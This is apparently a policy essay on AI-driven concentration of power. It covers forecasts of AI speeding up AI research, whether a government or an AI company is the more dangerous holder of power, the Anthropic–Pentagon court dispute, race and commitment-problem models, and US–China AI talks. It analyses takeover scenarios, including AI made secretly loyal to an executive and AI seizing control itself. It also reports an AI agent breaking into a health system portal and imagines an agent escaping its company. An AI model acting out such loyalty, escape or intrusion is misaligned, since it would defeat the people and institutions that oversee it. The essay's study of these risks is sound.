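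METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings don't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. If OpenAI and Google have sped up just as much, the companies are still a few months apart, but each month of lead is worth more. METR's estimate was lower when it included other developers' models. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

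### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to ask how soon AI could replace the best human researchers. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to project what would follow from that speedup.

| Method | When AI could replace the best human researchers |
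| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the feedback loop, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Its date moves later if its runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The other methods in the table leave out this feedback, which tends to make their dates too late, but employees may be exaggerating how much AI helps them, which would have the opposite effect.

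The forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. They have also erred by expecting progress to be too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

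None of this makes 2027 implausible, but the dates should have wide margins of error. The forecasts also predict the pace of progress, not the gap between developers. If progress speeds up as much as the full model suggests, the companies' present gap of a few months could become a very large difference in capability within a year.

### The case that people and organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. An AI system might discover a drug in a week, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found faster ways to test it. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight Institute's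 *AI as Normal Technology*.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that the evidence for self-improving AI is as strong as it seems. Most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as whether a program runs, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In the team's first experiments with open-ended research, AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. The team plans to repeat these tests as models improve.

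The rejected papers are compatible with METR's result because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and people at Anthropic can still choose the research questions while AI does much of the coding. The experiments give a reason to expect progress to slow when the remaining work is mostly judgement, but they tested agents from mid-2026 or earlier, which is a long time ago at the current pace of AI progress.

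Slow adoption is also less of an obstacle inside an AI company than in a hospital. A developer can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without asking a regulator or persuading a customer. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about slow adoption in medicine and most of the economy, and one company could still build a huge lead in software. The importance of that lead would depend on how much power it gave the company.

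### Software, factories, weapons and political support

Some kinds of power need little except software and chips. A company far ahead in AI could find flaws in other countries' computer systems, write more persuasive propaganda and trade more profitably, all from its existing data centres. A large software lead could therefore be dangerous within weeks.

Factories take longer to build than AI takes to improve, and MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss an industrial explosion separately from the growth of AI's abilities. Suppose a robot factory takes two years to build and AI can't shorten this. Two companies that started building three months apart would open their factories three months apart, even if the leader's robot designs were thirty months ahead. A country with slightly worse AI and many more factories might still produce more robots than either company. The leader's advantage in production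 would become overwhelming only if AI also sped up construction, mining and the making of machine tools.

Cotra thinks that a company with a vast amount of superintelligent labour could plausibly develop weapons that threatened the US military, though this depends on how fast AI improves. Designing a weapon is mostly mental work, but building and testing one takes materials, machinery and space, and is harder to hide. An army that already owned robots and drones would be more vulnerable, because a leading developer that could hack them would not need a factory to build its own.

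A better model also doesn't give its owner the loyalty of judges, police officers or voters. A company that wanted to take power without that loyalty would have to deceive these people, pay them or make them unnecessary. A head of state already has an army and much of this support, so a smaller lead in AI could be enough.

### What would settle the question

Several observations over the next year or two would help show whether one developer is likely to gain a decisive lead or whether slower changes in society will hold it back.

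- Independent evaluators could run the same private tests on the best internal models of several companies. A gap that stayed at three months while the difference in scores widened would support Cotra. If the scores converged, copying or shared limits would be keeping the companies together.
- Developers could report how their pace changes when their supply of chips does not. Continued acceleration with a fixed number of chips would be strong evidence that AI research can feed on itself.
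- AI agents might start to produce research that experts accept without people choosing the questions. If they still can't by the end of 2028, after every date in the forecasters' table, Kapoor and colleagues' doubts will look much stronger.
- The lag of open-weight models could shrink from months to weeks as progress speeds up. This would mean that followers were copying fast enough to offset the leader's acceleration.
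- Drug trials, factory construction and weapons programmes could become several times faster, or stay much as they are. If they stay the same while AI research races ahead, a software lead will bring far less power over the physical world, though it will still be dangerous to anyone whose defences run on computers.

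## Is a government or a company the more dangerous holder of power?

A company that pulled far ahead in AI would still have no army, while its government would have an army but weaker AI. Which is more dangerous depends on how easily each could get what it lacks. Companies start with far smaller economic resources than the largest countries. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and that no country earns more than a quarter.

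The answer also depends on what "dangerous" means. A president might be more likely than a chief executive to seize power but rule less badly afterwards. Most of the debate is about who is more likely to seize power.

### The same tests for both

| Test | Head of government | Head of an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armed force | Commands soldiers and police from the start | Would have to build weapons, hack the army's machines or win over its officers |
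| Legal authority | Can tax, arrest and requisition | Can refuse to sell, and can set the terms of a contract |
| Legitimacy | Soldiers and officials are used to obeying the office | Nobody outside the company has a duty to obey |
| Secrecy | Can jail people who reveal secrets, but some legislators and judges get to see them | Can keep a model internal, and few outsiders have a right to inspect it |
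| Removal | Voters or legislators can do it in a democracy, but a dictator may fall only to a coup | The board can do it, unless the chief executive controls the board |
| Resisting the other | Can ban, prosecute or take over the company | Can sue, complain publicly or withdraw its product |

Legitimacy can make a head of government more dangerous than the head of a company. Soldiers who would ignore an order from a chief executive might obey the same order from a president, because they routinely obey presidents and have no time to ask a court whether this order is lawful.

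Removing a president or a chief executive is harder than the rules suggest. Convicting an impeached US president takes two-thirds of the Senate, which has never convicted one. A company board can act overnight, but its decision may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. If AI had been doing those employees' jobs, their threat would have put little pressure on the board. The outcome would then have depended on whether the AI took instructions from the board or from Altman.

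Dictators have fewer formal limits, but they depend on people they can't trust. A general who is good at winning wars is also well placed to stage a coup, so dictators often promote loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes how AI could help dictators by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them. A dictator who replaced his generals would still have to trust whoever trained the AI, so some of the generals' power would pass to its developer.

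### One forecaster's estimates

In a November 2026 article for Forethought's newsletter, nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at 23%. This is one author's judgement, and it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Someone who gave a 60% chance to both conditions holding would put this part of the risk at about 14%. If AI did not do what its controllers intended, it might take control itself, which is a separate risk.

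Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. To do so, China would first have to overcome its shortage of advanced chips. In the other route, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. They would have to get past courts, legislators, rival companies and their own staff.

Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%. The main reason nonplus gives is that a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

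These numbers, for which nonplus gives wide ranges, combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no evidence. The ranking is also fragile. If company heads were twice as likely to get past their governments, their routes would add up to about 16%, slightly more than the roughly 15% left for everyone else.

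### A government that depends on one company

A company might still overcome its government if the army and the police came to rely on its AI, as Cotra fears. If that AI were loyal to the chief executive, the government would be in much the same position as one staffed by foreign double agents. Officials may see that the company is too powerful, but they would need the company's systems to stop it.

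The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Officials might then still be able to stop the company but not realise in time that they needed to. In one scenario that 80,000 Hours discussed with Rose Hadshar, the executives of a single company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world.

Until then, the company would be vulnerable. Police could arrest its executives and cut the power to its data centres, and an army that noticed it was growing dependent on the company could insist on a second supplier. Cotra's scenario could therefore happen only if the intelligence explosion were very fast or officials were very inattentive. Governments often do become dependent on a supplier without much thought, because each contract makes sense by itself.

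As long as several companies have similar AI, the greater danger looks like a head of government, who already has everything on the list except the technology and can buy that. A company becomes about as dangerous if its lead grows faster than its government can respond.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, fought over who sets the limits on military AI. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and their terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

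In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the government usually reserves the supply-chain risk label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

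| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbids defence contractors to do any business with the company |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
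| March 26 | A California judge suspends the bans and one designation |
| April 8 | An appeals court in Washington leaves a second designation in force while it considers the case |
| August 27 | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it brought two court cases because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, the company argued that the government had punished it for its opinions, given it no chance to respond beforehand and exceeded its legal powers. Judge Rita Lin agreed on all three points but rejected a separate claim that the president had violated the separation of powers.

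The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door after delivery. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found this hard to believe. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and afterwards his department continued to negotiate, telling the company "we are very close here".

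In Washington, Anthropic's side also argued that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude. In April the judges accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while it waited, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but they refused to pause the designation. In September the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

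Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that the military can't plan properly if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, including those where contractors had built it in. The California judgment still blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The company was considering asking the full Washington court to review its case. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had predicted that the government would appeal in California.

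### What each side could do to the other

The government could hurt Anthropic within days, and the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But Anthropic could still refuse, explain its reasons publicly and win one of its two cases. Four days after losing the other case, it signed the White House accord with the president who had banned it, and it went public less than two months after the loss.

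Much of the Pentagon's leverage came from having other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that those suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have "veto power" over his department. Anthropic had leverage because the military valued its product and could not replace it immediately. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude suggests that the Pentagon already depended on it to some extent. By August, the government and Anthropic were discussing the company's newer model, Mythos.

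Anthropic had much less control over Claude than the word "veto" suggests. The two limits were only terms in a contract, and the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use. If officials had secretly ignored the terms, Anthropic might have found out only from a leak.

The September ruling also poses a problem for training military AI to refuse unlawful orders. Two judges accepted unpredictability as a reason to exclude a supplier, and a system that may refuse orders is less predictable for its commanders.

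Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for concentration of power. The dispute is good evidence that officials will punish a company that refuses them, but weak evidence about conflicts over superintelligence. The Pentagon could manage without Claude, but if only one company had superintelligence, a government could not buy an equivalent elsewhere and would have more reason to force that company to cooperate. These two cases did not test whether Hegseth could have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic also could not have resisted soldiers sent to its data centres, while a company with superintelligence might be able to.

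The courts were also slow compared with AI progress. Seven months passed between Hegseth's deadline and the Washington ruling. If research ran ten times as fast as normal, AI would make nearly six years' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

### Nationalisation and the power to refuse

Nationalising a company would stop it from overpowering the state, but it would also take away its power to refuse the government's demands. If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth or another official could have removed both limits by instructing staff to do so, and there would have been no company to sue him. Employees could still have resigned or leaked documents, but they would have risked prison for leaking secret ones.

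Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. He fears that the executive branch would then control which models developers release and what values they train into them.

Supporters of nationalisation can reply that nobody elected Amodei. Congress sets a public agency's budget and can make it accept inspectors, and voters can replace the president who runs it. A company can drop the limits it sets itself whenever its managers change their minds. These are good reasons to put the limits in law, but they justify public ownership only if Congress and the courts can still restrain the president. The need to nationalise would be greatest when a company was about to become more powerful than the state, which is also when taking over its AI would add the most to a president's power.

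### A leader and a company acting together

A company can't check a president it is helping. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need AI that followed unlawful orders and engineers willing to build it. A company's chief executive with similar ambitions would need protection from the police and access to the army's machines. Each could supply what the other needed, and the president could classify the project. The East India Company is a partial precedent. Under a royal charter, it came to rule much of India with its own army, until the British government took over in 1858.

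A government and a company could begin to collude without a plot, through steps that might each look like ordinary purchasing. A president could reward an obliging supplier with contracts and chips, and the supplier could gradually remove whatever refusals the president disliked. In January 2026, for example, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. That rule is defensible for an army, but it lets the government's own lawyers decide, at least at first, what is lawful. The dispute over Claude at least produced public court records, whereas a president and a chief executive who agreed with each other would have no reason to go to court.

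Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best way to take over the world might be to first stage a coup in whichever country leads in superhuman AI, probably the United States.

A president and a chief executive who tried to seize power together would have good reason to distrust each other. Once the AI worked, the president could order the chief executive's arrest, and the chief executive might have secretly made the AI loyal to himself. This distrust might discourage some of them from trying, but it would not help the public much if they went ahead, because whichever partner betrayed the other first could end up ruling alone.

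Inspectors who reported only to the president or to the company's board would be useless against an alliance between the two. Legislators, judges and competing developers would have a better chance of exposing it, but they would need legal access to both the company's models and the government's contracts.

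## Can rivals with opposed interests make agreements that last?

Conspirators have good reason to distrust each other's promises, and so do governments that want to prevent a takeover. Agreements to halt development, run a joint project or share profits work only if rivals keep their word. A careful developer may lose to a reckless one, power may shift after a deal, and people at home may gain from blocking or breaking it.

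### Why developers cut corners in a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models a race to build the first very powerful AI. It has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
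- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind a rival's success, and at 1 it considers that as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 in a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With five fully hostile teams and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

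The table shows the chance of disaster for other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

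More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. This happens because only weak teams take big risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

Hostility between rivals always makes the race more dangerous, so anything that makes losing less painful, such as a guaranteed share of the winner's profits, makes it safer.

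Surprisingly, information about rivals makes the race in the model more dangerous. A leader that sees a competitor close behind has a strong reason to drop precautions, while one that knows it is far ahead can keep them with less risk of losing. Teams that know nothing about their rivals' progress can't react to a close race. This result weighs against proposals to publish how capable each company's internal AI systems are. But the teams in the model can't negotiate, and inspectors who reveal a rival's progress could also check whether it is keeping a promise to slow down.

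The model also assumes that there is one winner, that caution always costs speed, and that fully hostile teams consider a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the last assumption. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less and are evenly matched. In other cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to, or a cautious leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it.

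A simplified version shows how much they would have to fear a catastrophe. Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, so each expects 0.5. A state that cheats has an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Cheating is therefore worse than pausing only if *C* is more than about 2.3, meaning a catastrophe is over twice as bad as a safe win is good. If the other state is already racing, pausing gives up any chance of victory and leaves the risk in place, so racing is better however large *C* is.

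*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, which predicts that rivals will race even when they expect a net loss from racing, because letting someone else go first looks even worse. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses won't work, since they don't change these incentives.

All of these models assume the players think they are in a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. They may be right about China's intentions, but intentions can change quickly, and neither government can see much of what the other's developers are doing.

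### The commitment problem

War destroys things both sides want, so there is nearly always a division of the spoils that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree on such a division.

One reason rivals fail to reach agreements is that governments know things about their own strength that they can't credibly reveal. Before its 1904 war with Russia, Japan knew its army was better than Russia believed. Russia would have suspected a bluff if Japan had simply said so, and explaining its war plans as proof would have made them less effective. An AI developer has a similar problem, because the best proof of a secret breakthrough would also help rivals copy it.

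The other reason is the commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even if both sides know everything. In an invented example, a leader and a laggard are competing for a prize worth 1, such as control over how people use superintelligence. Today the laggard has a 40% chance of winning an open contest, in which each side would lose 0.1 whoever wins. The laggard expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from the contest, and the leader expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Avoiding it would prevent a combined loss of 0.2, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives the laggard between 0.3 and 0.5.

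The leader promises to hand over 0.3 once it has superintelligence. By then, the laggard's chance of winning will have fallen to 5%, and a contest will be worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to it. The laggard would then rather accept nothing than fight, so the leader need not offer anything. Because the laggard can foresee this, the promise is worthless to it, and it does better by starting the contest now. This is true even if the leader intends to keep its promise, because the laggard can't be sure that the leader, or its successor, still will.

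The laggard couldn't save the deal by bargaining harder, because after the shift the leader could secure 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting and so would never give up more than 0.15. That is half of what the laggard expects from a contest today. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that such bargains break down when power shifts by more than the two sides together save by keeping the peace. Here the leader's fighting position improves by 0.35, and peace saves only 0.2.

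If the laggard's chance fell to only 20%, the leader could secure 0.7 by fighting. A laggard that bargained well could then still get 0.3. The laggard therefore doesn't need to stay equal to the leader, though it needs to remain strong enough to make a broken promise expensive. Several kinds of guarantee could help:

- The leader could pay at once. A transfer of 0.3 today would settle the matter, provided the leader couldn't use superintelligence to take it back.
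- The laggard could keep something the leader needs, such as a key to the model weights or control of a chip factory. If this kept its chance at 40%, the promise of 0.3 would hold.
- The leader could slow down, so that power shifted in smaller steps and it paid something at each step.
- Other countries could agree to punish a broken promise, as long as the leader didn't become stronger than all of them together.
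- Developers could train the AI to refuse to help its own country dominate others, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests. The laggard would need to inspect the training and be sure that nobody could later change it.

The first two have precedents. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reasons to attack. Powell finds the same logic in the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of how democracies began. They argue that elites who faced a revolution gave people the vote because they couldn't credibly promise to keep sharing their wealth once the danger had passed. By the same reasoning, workers today have more to gain from a permanent share of control than from a promise of future payments.

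Repeated dealings often keep people honest because a cheat loses future business. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers, who can't rely on this because whoever is shot in the back can't retaliate later. A country that lost to a superintelligent rival might be in the same position.

An advantage to striking first also makes a deal less likely to last. If a contest would do each side damage equal to 10% of the value of what they are competing for, Fearon's formula implies that no peaceful split can last once a country's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if its opponent does. AI that was very good at disabling an opponent's computers could create such an advantage.

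The commitment problem doesn't make war inevitable. Germany's fear of Russia's growing army made it more willing to risk war in 1914, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. The United States knew that it would eventually lose its monopoly on nuclear weapons, yet it didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. A laggard in AI might also decide that a contest was too dangerous and hope that the leader would be generous. The problem is most worrying if superintelligence shifts power within months, because Powell's condition depends on how fast the shift happens. If the shift took decades, rivals could renegotiate many times while each could still hurt the other.

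### Company money and domestic politics

Treating a country as a single player hides the people inside it who would gain or lose from an agreement. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that governments often rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them, because the companies add to national power. For example, the United States could have worked with other countries to regulate the internet, but preferred to leave it to private companies and use their reach for surveillance.

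The companies also have direct access to politicians. In the last week of September 2026, Amodei dined alone with President Trump on Sunday and took ideas for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader on Monday, according to Görgen. Trump and the companies signed the White House accord on Tuesday.

The AI industry is funding opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light national regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Voters now hear competing messages, which is better than hearing only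 those one side pays for. But both sides rely on money from the AI industry, and people who would prefer to stop development altogether have no donor of comparable size.

State governments complicate any national bargain. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State laws can keep some rules in place while Congress is deadlocked, but the Constitution doesn't let California or New York sign a treaty with China. A president can make an informal agreement with China alone, but the next president can drop it. In theory, a treaty lasts longer, but it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Both sides therefore have reason to doubt that an agreement would last, since the next American president might abandon it and perhaps no one in China could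 make Xi keep it.

Competition law can hinder companies even when they want to cooperate. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

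The subscribers will have to prove that the companies actually agreed on something, because competitors can usually express the same opinion in public without breaking the law. But even a weak case could make company lawyers nervous about private meetings. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing safety research, but a joint slowdown would be much safer legally if a regulator ordered it.

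The leading AI companies are planning to write some of the rules themselves. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would help decide how companies report incidents. Such a body could set technical standards faster than a legislature, but a company that disliked its rules could leave.

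Employees can put pressure on companies and governments. In 2018, Google's staff pushed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Reis sees AI researchers as political actors because being hard to replace gives them this leverage. That leverage will shrink as AI takes over their work.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

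*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use its preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is harmless so far, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty banning superintelligence, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any AI.

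Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to build the channel for reporting risks and to compare the two countries' methods of testing large models (凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)). At the summit on November 19, Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control. Trump told the leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but Bloomberg reported that he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says he specifically opposed global rules.

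Trump and Xi agreed that they wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI, and discussed superintelligence without going into its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean one officer approving hundreds of targets an hour, and neither government can easily check the other's command systems.

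The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese network. It therefore helps with the problem of hidden information, but not with the commitment problem, because neither country has made a concession that would restrain it if it gained a decisive lead. The United States also tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those controls and an unfinished tariff deal among the main threats to the current calm.

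### The United Nations and countries without frontier AI

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that assesses evidence about AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state can take part. Neither body can inspect a data centre or stop a training run. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel has published a brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents.

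In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed another forum, a World AI Cooperation Organization, to coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI. Its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai. The proposal appeals to governments with few chips and little hope of a vote in an American project. It would also give China influence over the organisation's agenda. The United States has an obvious interest in staying out, but by also opposing UN bodies, it makes the Chinese alternative more attractive.

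Many countries want a bigger role. The UN estimated in 2024 that only seven countries, all rich, belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that more than a hundred belonged to none. Chesterman writes that governments at that year's UN summit had neither the will nor the money for an ambitious new institution. Governments without frontier developers have mostly asked for practical things, such as affordable computing power, training for their engineers, models that work in their languages, and a share of the economic gains. In 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese-led UN resolution on building countries' AI capabilities, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote.

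They also need to know when another country's AI harms them. Görgen describes how an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but told the government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. Australia is a rich American ally, and a poorer country would probably have had even more trouble getting an answer.

These governments have little power to block a superintelligence project, though some could bargain with minerals, cheap energy, data or access to their markets. They would be stronger if they bargained together. But a company or superpower can offer one of them a data centre in exchange for leaving the group, and the first to accept may get the best terms.

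### Why a shared interest may not be enough

The best reason to hope for lasting agreements is that almost everyone would be worse off if someone else dominated the world. Suppose ten equally strong rivals could either compete for everything or each keep a tenth. If they compete, each has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing, and the average share is still a tenth, minus whatever the contest uses up or destroys. A rival would choose to compete only if it liked risk or expected better odds than the others.

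Contenders often do expect better odds. If the United States and China each thought it had a 70% chance of winning, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by competing, both would demand at least 60% of it. Those demands add up to 120%, so no split could satisfy both. Evaluators could bring the demands closer together by giving both governments the same honest estimate of who was ahead, but the race model suggests that this information might also make a close race more reckless.

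Hostile governments have nevertheless agreed to limit very dangerous weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against each other's missiles, which deliberately left both countries vulnerable. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. These agreements are encouraging because neither government had to trust the other's intentions. Each kept enough weapons to retaliate if the other cheated, the kind of guarantee that the laggard in the example above lacks.

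The record also gives reason for caution. The Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. The United States left the 1972 missile defence treaty in 2002, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. Such agreements can work for decades and still end when one side decides it no longer needs them. An agreement on superintelligence that lasted a few decades would be extremely valuable, but only if nobody used the time to prepare a secret project.

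Even when countries share an interest in restraint, each government prefers to let another go first, because a country that slows its companies down bears the losses alone while every other country benefits from the lower risk. The gains from continuing go to a few companies, investors and officials who follow the subject every day, while the benefits of restraint are spread over billions of people who follow it less closely. In polls that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Politicians can ignore that majority if few people base their vote on the issue.

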